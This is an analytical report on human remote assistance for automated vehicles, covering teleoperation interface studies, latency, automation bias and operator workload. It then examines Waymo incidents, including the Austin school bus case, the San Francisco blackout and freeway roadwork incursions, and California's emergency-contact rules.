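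Fourteen people, 12 of them with extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles, tried a click-through prototype. They worked through a police roadblock, a busy junction and an obstacle in the road. One participant particularly liked that the screen repeated traffic signs the car had already passed, because an operator is "landing from nowhere". Six wanted an all-round view, especially to the rear. Three said the live video was so dominant that they might miss a warning at the edge of the screen.

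The prototype scored 2.8 overall on a standard usability questionnaire, where 1 is best and 7 is worst. This was about the same as the average for other systems. Its worst score was 3.5, for information quality.

*Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport* (2021), by Carmen Kettwich, Andreas Schrank and Michael Oehl, describes a workstation they designed for staff who help driverless shuttle buses. It had six monitors and a touchscreen. Experts who tried it considered the design suitable, but some found the information overwhelming, and some said one monitor would be enough.

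Asking beginners what to leave out of the display is also risky. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml had 18 beginners help a car in six filmed situations and then rate each item on the display from 1 to 7. All 18 gave the front camera a 7. The map averaged 1.7, whereas several of Tener and Lanir's experienced operators had asked for more map. The beginners could solve every situation from the video, so they had little reason to look at anything else.

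### Fog and divided attention

An experiment with a refined version of the shuttle workstation measured how a second mental task affects operators. Thirty-four engineering graduates handled requests while listening to a digit every five seconds and saying whether it matched the one they had heard two digits earlier. The memory task stood in for other work, such as talking to a passenger.

Without the memory task, participants rated their own situation awareness at 7.4 to 7.8 on average, depending on the type of request, on a scale from −5 to 13. With the task, the averages fell to about 6. Participants took roughly six seconds to accept a new request in both conditions, so accepting a request quickly is a poor indicator of how well somebody will understand the scene.

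The memory task also seemed to lengthen the work itself by about four seconds, but this could be due to chance. Everyone did the trials without the memory task first, so practice may have made its effect look smaller.

A person who overlooks a cyclist doesn't know it, so collisions are a more objective test than self-ratings. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) put 37 people in charge of a simulated shuttle that had to turn left across traffic after a signal failure. The participants watched the oncoming vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and pressed a button when they thought the gap was long enough.

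In half the trials, fog cut visibility to 25 metres, a distance an oncoming car at 40 km/h covers in just over two seconds. In fog, participants had more collisions, turned closer to oncoming vehicles and felt they understood the situation less well.

In some trials, the software used the vehicle's other sensors to draw boxes around the relevant road users. The boxes reduced collisions and mental workload, and brought performance in fog close to the level in clear weather. *Assisting the Remote Assistant* (Schrank, Wendorff and Oehl, 2024), an earlier online study, had similar results with coloured laser-scanner points laid over poor video. It also tested what people had noticed.

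The boxes also made people slower to decide, which the researchers had not expected. People who could see more of the traffic may have turned down more gaps, in which case the slower decisions were better ones. The boxes mark only things the sensors detect, and an operator who gets used to them may search less carefully for a cone the sensors missed.

The camera's position mattered much less, with no significant overall effect on collisions, situation awareness or workload. Participants reportedly decided faster with a bird's-eye view than with a third-person view from behind and above the vehicle, but it is unclear which view was which. The published table of camera settings places the "bird's-eye" camera 7 metres up at a shallow angle and the "third-person" camera 30 metres up, pointing straight down, which is the reverse of how the researchers define the two views. They may have swapped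 the labels only in the table, but until they clarify this, the result is not a reliable basis for choosing a camera.

Schrank's (2026) doctoral thesis on this line of work, *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface*, also concludes that highlighting road users helps and that changing the camera view has no major effect. These experiments varied what people saw and how busy they were. They did not compare participants with and without motion or street sound, so they can't show how much the loss of those cues contributes to mistakes.

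### Answering, choosing, drawing or driving

An operator can help the taxi at the cones by answering a question, approving a plan, choosing one of several paths, placing waypoints for the car to connect, or drawing a whole path. Three experiments compared some of these methods.

In the shuttle experiment, the graduates cleared the vehicle to drive through a puddle, chose a new route around a closed road, or placed waypoints around a parked vehicle. In Nick and colleagues' experiment, participants used a touch pen to draw a path, place waypoints, or label the obstacle as "free", "static object" or "dynamic object".

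In the third experiment, *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 people to guide simulated cars through motorway roadworks with a mouse. The table gives the average time from accepting a request to finishing it, followed by workload, measured by a standard questionnaire on a scale of about 20 points, where higher is worse. The *Introducing ROADS* column shows only workload because participants had a fixed two minutes.

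| Form of help | Shuttle workstation | Nick and colleagues | Colley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the vehicle to proceed | 33 s / 6.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Label the obstacle | Not tested | 28 s / 5.0 | Not tested |
| Choose a proposed route or path | 46 s / 6.6 | Not tested | 6.1 |
| Place waypoints | 51 s / 6.7 | 36 s / 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Draw a path | Not tested | 34 s / 6.9 | 9.7 |

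The tasks and screens differed between columns, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons across a row. The time differences between Nick and colleagues' methods could be due to chance, but labelling was significantly less work than the other two methods.

People took 28 seconds to press one of three buttons, and only about five seconds longer to draw a path. They probably spent most of that time looking at the scene and deciding what it meant, so a simpler form of input can save only a few seconds. A designer who wants faster answers should first try to make the scene easier to understand.

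Participants' preferences between waypoints and drawing differed in the two experiments that tested both. Nick and colleagues' participants liked waypoints least, partly because they didn't know how many points to set or how far apart, while Colley and colleagues' participants liked drawing least and called it imprecise and slow. The equipment and the distance probably explain the difference. Drawing a short line around one obstacle with a pen is much easier than drawing 600 metres of motorway with a mouse. At the default zoom, guiding a car through the roadworks took at least ten drawn lines or seven waypoint inputs, but only three choices between proposed paths.

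Choosing a path was the clear favourite in Colley and colleagues' experiment. It led to the fewest neglected cars and the least straying from the middle of the lane. Cars strayed over a third more when operators set waypoints or drew a path. But the software always offered at least one good path, and it based its paths on the available lanes, so they would naturally score well on lane-keeping. Colley and colleagues recommend that operators choose a path by default and set waypoints when every proposed path is bad. At the cones, that could happen if the software had misidentified which lane was open.

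The shuttle experiment and the study by Nick and colleagues recorded how long people took and how they felt, but not whether they gave the right help. The left-turn experiment is better in this respect because a bad decision could end in a simulated crash.

Driving directly gives the operator the most freedom. In Tener and Lanir's study, 13 of the 14 participants thought high-level commands were a realistic way to guide a car, but four wanted a steering wheel at the busy junction. One said a motorcycle might appear and she would want to swerve at once. Another estimated that commands would suit seven cases out of ten.

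*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) describes direct control as mostly efficient, but with reduced situation awareness, a high mental workload and sensitivity to network problems. Direct control also ends with a handover back to the car. In the process experts laid out for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the remote driver returns the car to a safe state and asks it to resume, and the car checks its own confidence before accepting the request.

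Tener and Lanir treat it as an open question whether advising a car takes less of an operator's time than driving it remotely. An operator who has sent the command "Bypass from Left" may still have to watch until the car is past the obstacle, so a ten-second command could occupy the operator for a minute.

### What the 300-millisecond figure measures

In *Teleoperation*, Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019) had 28 people drive a simulated car remotely in several scenarios with different delays, and measured driving performance and perceived workload. Performance was already worse at about 300 milliseconds, and participants became less confident in remote driving over the course of the study. A variable delay did not consistently make their driving worse. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey relies on this study when it warns that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving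 dangerous.

The experiment identified a delay at which people drove less well in a simulator. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how many more crashes the delay would cause on a road. A remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the command to travel back, so the figure is comparable with a company's latency only if both numbers cover one direction or both cover the round trip.

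Delay harms remote driving because drivers constantly correct their steering. At 50 km/h, a car moves about four metres in 300 milliseconds. If it drifts left, the remote driver sees the drift late, and the car drifts further before the correction takes effect. The video still shows the old position, so the driver may steer too far right and then have to steer back.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public* (2026) notes that the automated driving system still carries out the driving actions when a remote assistant says that the right lane is closed, so the assistant is not part of this loop.

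Advice can still go out of date. Suppose workers rearrange the cones at random, on average once every half hour. If t is the time between the picture and the car's action, and τ is the average time between changes, the chance that the answer is out of date is

1 − e^(−t/τ)

With t at 30 seconds and τ at 1,800, the chance is 1.65%. Another 300 milliseconds of latency raises it only to 1.67%.

Delay would matter almost as much to an operator choosing a gap in traffic as it does to a remote driver. Participants in the left-turn experiment only pressed a button, but their timing determined whether the shuttle hit somebody. A sensible limit on delay therefore depends on how quickly the operator's answer can become wrong, which varies among tasks labelled "assistance".

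Colley and colleagues cite advice from Cummings and colleagues that remote operators should take over driving only when a vehicle has pulled over or is travelling below 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla limits its remote drivers to the same speed. Colley and colleagues also cite work by Kang and colleagues on how sharper pictures add to the delay. A remote driver may have to accept a blurrier picture to get it sooner, while an assistant looking at a stationary row of cones would usually do better to wait for a sharp one.

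### When the car suggests the answer

The car could ask "Do the cones close the right lane?", which leaves the judgement to the assistant. It could instead include its own guess, as in "The right lane looks open. Continue?", and could also add that it is 90% sure. Each addition gives the assistant useful information but also makes it easier to agree without looking properly. This tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking is called automation bias.

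The experiments above did not measure this bias, because they did not give people the same scene with different wording. Participants in Colley and colleagues' study preferred the method that relied most on the car's suggestions, but a good path was always available, so a careful operator and one who clicked on the first plausible path could have got much the same result.

Overall accuracy would also do little to distinguish an assistant who approves every plan from one who checks them. Suppose a car proposes 1,000 plans and 950 are right. An assistant who approves them all is right 95% of the time. One who catches 30 of the 50 bad plans and rejects no good ones is right 98% of the time. These scores are close, but the first assistant lets through 50 bad plans and the second 20. Researchers should therefore report the share of bad plans that people catch and the share of good plans that they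 wrongly reject.

Bad proposals may be too rare for an ordinary experiment to study. In Colley and colleagues' experiment, participants handled 230 requests by choosing a path. If one in 100 of those requests had lacked a good option, the whole experiment would have included two or three such cases. Researchers can add more bad proposals, but people who have just seen several become suspicious and may catch more of them than they would at work.

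Some indirect evidence suggests that people are too trusting. Cabitza and colleagues found that non-experts tend to miss errors in an AI system's explanations, but that finding comes from outside driving, and a remote assistant with live video has a better chance of noticing a mistake. By contrast, four of Tener and Lanir's experienced operators were reluctant to use a U-turn command that the interface offered at the busy junction, because it would not get the car through. Operators evidently don't accept every option, but a U-turn that defeats the purpose of the trip is easier to reject than a path that looks fine and ends at a trench.

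Tener and Lanir's design shows another way a suggestion can mislead. Software diagnoses the problem and shows the commands that fit it, while the complete list is in another tab. If the software diagnoses "obstacle" when the real problem is a police officer waving the car back, every suggested command may be a way round the obstacle. The operator then has to reject the diagnosis before thinking of the right command.

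A stated confidence would help if it were accurate, because assistants could then spend longer on the "60%" cases than on the "95%" ones. But a car that is confidently wrong would direct their attention away from its worst mistakes. Bogg and Birrell, in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, tested a related display, which showed operators the probability that a car needed help, a timer for stationary cars, and an alert ten seconds after a car stopped. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions. This suggests that presentation affects whether operators step in, but it doesn't show whether they would agree less often with a wrong answer.

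One cautious option is for the car to ask the neutral question first and reveal its guess only after the assistant has answered. If the car is wrong in 10% of such cases and the assistant in 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 0.5%. Most errors would show up as disagreements, which a second person could examine. In fog, their mistakes would be related, so the benefit would be smaller. The method also takes longer, and it makes little sense when the car has no useful guess.

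The commands that operators send to the car also need clear wording. Five of Tener and Lanir's participants wanted changes to the command "Progress Slowly". One asked whether the car would creep forward and stop, or cover a fixed distance. An operator who expects the car to move one metre when it will move ten has given the wrong instruction, even if they understood the street correctly.

### Several cars and long shifts

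Colley and colleagues also varied how many cars asked for help at once. Each car was travelling at about 120 km/h and had 200 metres of path left, or six seconds of driving. A car without a new path stopped and blocked its lane. The table shows average workload and how much further each car strayed from the middle of its lane than when it alone asked for help.

| Cars asking at once | Workload | Extra deviation from the lane |
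|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | – |
| 2 | 7.8 | 17% |
| 3 | 8.9 | 34% |
| 4 | 9.5 | 25% |

Participants also missed more requests, and the number rose fastest when they had to draw the paths. With more than one car, they spent about 30% of their time looking at a second car's camera and only a few per cent looking at the list of waiting requests, where a new and more urgent request could easily go unnoticed. One participant suggested that the screen should switch to the most urgent car automatically after a short warning.

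Colley and colleagues conclude that one to three cars may be manageable, and they narrow this to two because, they say, satisfaction peaked there. This looks like a mistake, because lower scores on their scale mean higher satisfaction and two cars scored higher than one. Participants were apparently less satisfied with two cars than with one. The researchers make a similar mistake in their abstract, where they write that choosing a path led to lower satisfaction, although that method had the best score.

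Waymo's assistants avoid this juggling because they work in a shared pool. The four-car test is more like a small company with one person on duty. If all four cars ask for help at once and that person spends 40 seconds on each in turn, the fourth car waits two minutes. Planners would need to know how many extra operators a fleet needs while one of its vehicles has somebody's full attention, a question Colley and colleagues quote from Hashimoto and colleagues.

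Even an assistant who helps one car at a time has to keep switching from one street to another. The memory task in the shuttle experiment gives a rough idea of how much the work suffers if the assistant is still partly thinking about the previous car. The researchers suggest giving passenger calls to different staff, as Waymo already does.

Fatigue is harder to judge from these studies because their sessions were much shorter than the 12-hour shifts Aurora's specialists work. Nick and colleagues' sessions were meant to last 45 to 50 minutes, Colley and colleagues' lasted 80 minutes on average, and the shuttle experiment took about two and a half hours. People in Nick and colleagues' study also got faster because they saw the same six situations three times, and this improvement would mask any early tiredness. Nick and colleagues say that 18 requests are too few to study fatigue.

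Quiet shifts could also be a problem, because an operator who has waited 20 minutes for a request may take longer to notice it and start thinking about it. In experiments, requests come much closer together. Nick and colleagues left only three to eight seconds between them.

### How far students can stand in for staff

Colley and colleagues' participants averaged 24 years old and about 13 hours of video games a week, and had never controlled a vehicle remotely. Nick and colleagues' participants were aged 19 to 35. The shuttle experiment chose its participants more carefully, recruiting engineering graduates because German law requires such qualifications for the job. But that makes them less like Waymo's assistants, who need a driving licence and not an engineering degree.

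Beginners can probably show which conditions make the work harder. Fog also limits what trained staff can see, and there is little reason to think that experienced staff would find four cars easier than one. Beginners are a less reliable guide to the size of these effects. Staff who use the same screen every day should need fewer than 28 seconds to press a button, and they will have learnt which parts of the display to ignore. They may also have learnt that the car is nearly always right, which could make them more prone to automation bias than a student who has never seen the system.

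Experienced participants bring habits from the systems they already know. Most participants in Tener and Lanir's study had driven military or similar vehicles with a wheel, pedals or a joystick, and some asked for familiar features, including a camera that circles a spot from the air. They also clicked through still images, so they could not judge the speed of other traffic, and the prototype mostly left out what happens after a mistake.

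Tests on real vehicles solve part of this problem. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people, 13 of them with little or no experience, drove a full-size vehicle remotely around an obstacle course using three displays. The researchers recorded collisions, lap time, the distance from the stop line and the centre of the parking space, and how far the vehicle strayed from a reference path. These are good measures for remote driving, but a remote assistant's main risk is giving a wrong answer about the scene, which can send a car into a closed lane even if it follows its path exactly.

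The best people to test are the assistants. Companies could mix recorded scenes with known answers into an ordinary shift, vary the wording at random, and include some scenes in which the car's suggestion is wrong. No real car would depend on the replies. The assistants would know that such scenes turn up but not when, and they would be as tired, practised and trusting as usual.

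## When the request for help went wrong: investigations and records of incidents

Public records describe two failures of remote help in some detail. In Austin, a Waymo car asked a sensible question and got a wrong answer. In San Francisco, so many cars asked for help during a power cut that answers came too late. In several other incidents, it is unknown whether the car asked for help.

### A false answer in Austin

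At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The weather was clear and it was already light. The street has no central divider, so drivers coming the other way also had to stop.

The NTSB used video to reconstruct what happened next. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road, and then the remote assistant in Michigan replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and a car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

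Until the assistant answered, the Waymo car had behaved better than the traffic around it. Four cars had already passed the bus, which may have contributed to the mistake by making it look as if the bus's signals were off. This is only a guess, because the NTSB has not published what the assistant could see, how long they looked or why they answered "No".

Waymo had already corrected a different fault in how its cars behaved around school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that some cars stopped for a bus but set off again too early because the software classified the cars as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The fault appeared after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations. By 17 November, it had installed new software on all 3,067 affected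 cars.

The January incident came two months later, and the car waited for an answer before setting off. It therefore looks like a separate failure, in which the software acted cautiously and a human undid that caution. A software update cannot correct an assistant's mistaken belief about a bus, but it can change how the car uses the assistant's answer.

Nobody has published how many of the other school bus incidents involved remote assistants. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the November 2025 update was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency has identified happened after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the regulator's filing, reports that NHTSA's total is confidential. The Austin school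 district documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

The NTSB's investigation was still open in November 2026, and the agency had not announced a probable cause. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that investigators are also looking at a Waymo car that passed a bus on 25 March, cars that drove past lowered railway barriers, and one that drove the wrong way on a university campus. It is unknown whether any of those cars asked for help.

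### Why the car could not catch the mistake

All seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey say the car's own checks protect it against bad advice. The NTSB has not explained why those checks failed in Austin, but the likely reason is the kind of answer the car received.

Some invented numbers show how little protection the car has. Suppose its software puts the chance that the signals are active at 60%, and assumes that assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is

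(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%

So a car that weighs the evidence correctly will mostly trust the assistant's answer. If the car had put the probability that the signals were active at 99%, the same "No" would have lowered it to 50%, and the car should have stayed where it was. But a car that certain has little reason to ask, so cars are least able to catch a wrong answer on the questions where they most need help.

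The result also depends on the error rate that the car's software assumes for its assistants. If that rate is 5% for questions about school buses, the 1.5% rises to 7.3%, which is far too high a risk to take near children. Waymo has not published an error rate for this question or any other.

A better design could let the car act on one assistant's "Yes" but require a second assistant to confirm a "No", because a wrong "Yes" keeps the car waiting for another minute, while a wrong "No" sends it past children who are crossing the road. If each assistant is wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong once in 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same poor picture will often make the same mistake.

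It might be even better for the car not to ask for help. A school bus usually moves off within a minute or two, so waiting causes very little delay. The car in Austin would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the stop arms to fold.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the area. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and takes turns to go. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes these requests as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked well in smaller outages.

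In its filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo writes that its cars met dark traffic signals from about noon without notable problems. At about 3 p.m. the company began returning cars to their depots because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for help rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its taxi service and sped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to their depots.

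Darkness may have contributed to the surge, although Waymo does not mention it. The sun had set a few minutes before 5 p.m., and an unlit signal is harder to recognise in the dark.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's own account, drawing on the records of its emergency dispatchers, fire department and transport staff. Well before the surge, firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews.

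### Which numbers are right

Waymo's filing on the blackout reports 1,593 stops. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area that day, an average of about 1.9 stops per car, and one car could stop several times. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote after a hearing in March that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which cannot be right because there were too few cars in the area.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
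|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo |
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside assistance | Waymo |
| 63 | Cases in which people had to retrieve a car | SFCTA |
| 42 | Separate incidents reported to the city between 2 p.m. and midnight | SFMTA |

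There were probably 63 retrievals. Waymo writes that over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63, and SFCTA gives at least 63. SFMTA's figure of up to 64 is 4% of 1,593, rounded up. Some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops may include cars held up by a congested merge or by other drivers' erratic behaviour, so the figure is not a count of cars waiting for an answer at dark signals. It also omits every wait of less than two minutes. Each counted stop lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total, but the true figure could be many times higher. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted or how long requests took to be answered.

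The city recorded 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA believes it missed many others because its staff were busy running the buses and answering emergencies. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so stopping new rides evidently did not clear the streets of cars that were already stuck.

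Waymo and the city also disagree about how many cars the emergency services had to move. Waymo knew of two that first responders had switched out of automated driving and moved manually. The city has records of at least four that crews relocated. Firefighters first try to direct a stuck car with hand signals, and drive it themselves only if that and a call to the company fail. The counts may differ because a car that moved in response to hand signals could be included in the city's count but not in Waymo's.

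### On hold with Waymo

Like the cars, emergency dispatchers had to wait. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. They received about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day.

The average call lasted five minutes, but one lasted 53. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the caller was on hold for 53 minutes before anyone answered, but the city's filing states only that most of the call was spent on hold. Without that call, the average falls to about three and a half minutes, which is still a long time for a dispatcher with an ambulance stuck behind a car.

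An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and came across a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 to ask for someone to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient.

Eighteen minutes after that ambulance set out, firefighters left for a burning building. The city immediately sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area, and sent another five minutes later. A Waymo car still blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher called at 5:43 and was on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the first message.

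According to SFCTA, Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. This is a serious weakness because the hotline is most needed when cars are stuck, and cars are most likely to be stuck when remote staff are overloaded. A similar failure had occurred on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor.

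### How a queue gets out of hand

A simple calculation shows how cars can cross dark signals for five hours without much trouble and then jam within minutes. Suppose 70 assistants are on duty and each needs 20 seconds per request. Each can answer three requests a minute, so together they can answer 210. If 400 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by

400 − 210 = 190 requests a minute

At 200 requests a minute, there would be hardly any backlog. At 400 a minute, the backlog would reach 420 requests in just over two minutes. A car that asked for help then would wait two minutes for an answer, long enough to count as one of the stops in Waymo's filing.

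The figure of 70 assistants comes from Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, which gives it as the approximate number on duty worldwide in early 2026. There may have been more or fewer in December. The 20 seconds and the 400 requests are assumptions. The calculation also assumes all 70 were free to help San Francisco, although they were serving other cities too.

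The published figures suggest that 400 is much too high. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had led to one request, and all of them had come in the hour before Waymo suspended its service, there would have been about 117 requests a minute. Seventy assistants taking the assumed 20 seconds per request could have answered them all. The backlog must have had another cause. For example, assistants may have taken much longer than 20 seconds, few of them may have been free or qualified for this kind of request, or cars may have asked more than once.

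Suppose instead that 20 assistants were available and each request took a minute, so they could answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrived each minute, the backlog would grow by five a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars would be waiting, and the last would wait nearly 14 minutes. These inputs are also invented, but they fit the public record better than the first set. They show that a modest excess of requests can do as much harm as a huge one if it lasts.

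A queue of requests for help can also grow because a car waiting at a junction blocks the cars behind it, some of which may then ask for help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If three are stuck in a line, answering the last one doesn't help until the first has moved. Someone has to decide which request to answer first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

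Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suggested that the power cut might have disrupted the mobile network, or that the cars might have rejected everything their assistants recommended. Waymo's account of a backlog makes either less likely to have been the main cause, but both could happen in a worse emergency.

Smith also questions whether a car should be called Level 4 if it waits for an answer in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not. He argues that such a car is closer to Level 3, which relies on a person to respond. Level 3 is an awkward fit for an empty taxi, since nobody inside can take the wheel. But his objection is sound, because stopping in the middle of a junction is a poor fallback if the car has to stay there until someone is free to answer.

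### What Waymo changed

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests rather than hire more assistants. To answer 400 requests a minute at 20 seconds each, it would need 134 assistants instead of 70, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, and the cars there take this into account at dark signals. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance."

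This is a good solution for a blackout, because one person who knows the power is out can spare assistants hundreds of separate questions. It also removes the assistants' check, which was worth little if they nearly always replied that the car could go. Waymo has not published how often they told a car to wait.

The company also added an alert for staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. At the hearing it described a system for deciding which problems to deal with first, more training for hotline staff, and a line of communication that stays open during large events. Its representative Sam Cooper admitted that the company had not performed well that night.

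Waymo told the hearing less about whether its staff could cope next time. According to SFCTA, the company declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, when it would increase its capacity, or the ratio of remote operators to cars. The last refusal is odd, since two weeks earlier Waymo had published the two numbers needed to calculate the usual ratio. However, those numbers don't show how many people were available on the evening of the blackout.

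A marked blackout region will not help with every emergency. After an earthquake, cars might face fallen masonry, closed bridges and crowds in the road, and each could need a different response. SFMTA therefore treats the blackout mainly as a warning about larger fleets and larger disasters.

### The ambulance at the Austin shooting

Early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car was picking up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin. It stopped sideways across the road during a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. A bystander's video shows people shouting at the car to move.

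A police officer arrived about half a minute into the video and scanned a code on the side of the car to contact Waymo. According to Axios, he needed about 30 seconds to get access and nearly another minute to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car into a garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and police say the delay had no serious consequences.

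Waymo has not disclosed whether the car asked for help. It may have sent a request that nobody had answered, or it may have been trying to finish the turn by itself. Remote staff helped the officer, who moved the car himself.

A Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin, and another did so in San Francisco. These are only two cases, but the contrast is informative. In Austin, someone at the company responded quickly, a police officer happened to be nearby, and the car was gone within three minutes. In San Francisco, 27 minutes after their first call, staff were still asking when a crew would come.

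### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran across the road between two stationary vehicles. An empty Waymo car was approaching at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) states that a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. This preliminary account does not establish whether the car requested help or an automatic crash alert brought in the assistant.

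Remote help could hardly have prevented the collision, because the child appeared from behind another vehicle and a car at 17 mph travels 7.6 metres every second. The assistant's role began afterwards and was useful because a car cannot ask an injured child how she is or judge whether she needs an ambulance. Moving the car to the kerb also needed care, because it was safe only if the assistant knew where the child was.

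### Cones on the freeway

The incidents most similar to the taxi at the cones happened on motorways. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes where people were working. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

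Waymo updated the software in June and resumed driverless motorway trips on the 25th. The remedy included better recognition of roadworks, lower speeds where the car detects possible roadworks, and "more Remote Assistance capability" for a car that has entered a closed area.

The incursions started again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, when three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another car then tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

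Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into places where construction workers were present, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The company has recalled 4,488 cars and was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

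It is unknown whether any of these cars asked for help before they entered the closed lanes. If the software did not recognise the roadworks, it had no reason to request help. Methods for detecting uncertainty tend to miss this kind of confident mistake, and more remote assistants would not prevent it.

Help after a car has entered is also of limited use at motorway speed. At 60 mph a car covers about 270 metres in ten seconds, so it could pass a whole work crew before an assistant had understood the situation. The lower speed in Waymo's June remedy therefore matters because it gives the car and the assistant more time. The autumn incidents show that the full set of changes was not enough, but it is not clear from the public accounts which part failed.

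A second recall in November concerned people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November. It is also unknown whether this car asked for help, and an assistant looking through the same cameras might have lost sight of the officer too.

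### Rules on remote help and emergency contact

California's rules on emergency contact are the most specific. SFCTA names Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, as one source of the procedures Waymo must follow at emergency scenes. Its main requirements took effect in July 2026. Companies must maintain a telephone line for emergency officials and give people near a driverless car a way to speak to remote staff. They must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official message. That limit is far shorter than the delays dispatchers experienced during the blackout, but an instruction to leave does not free a stuck car.

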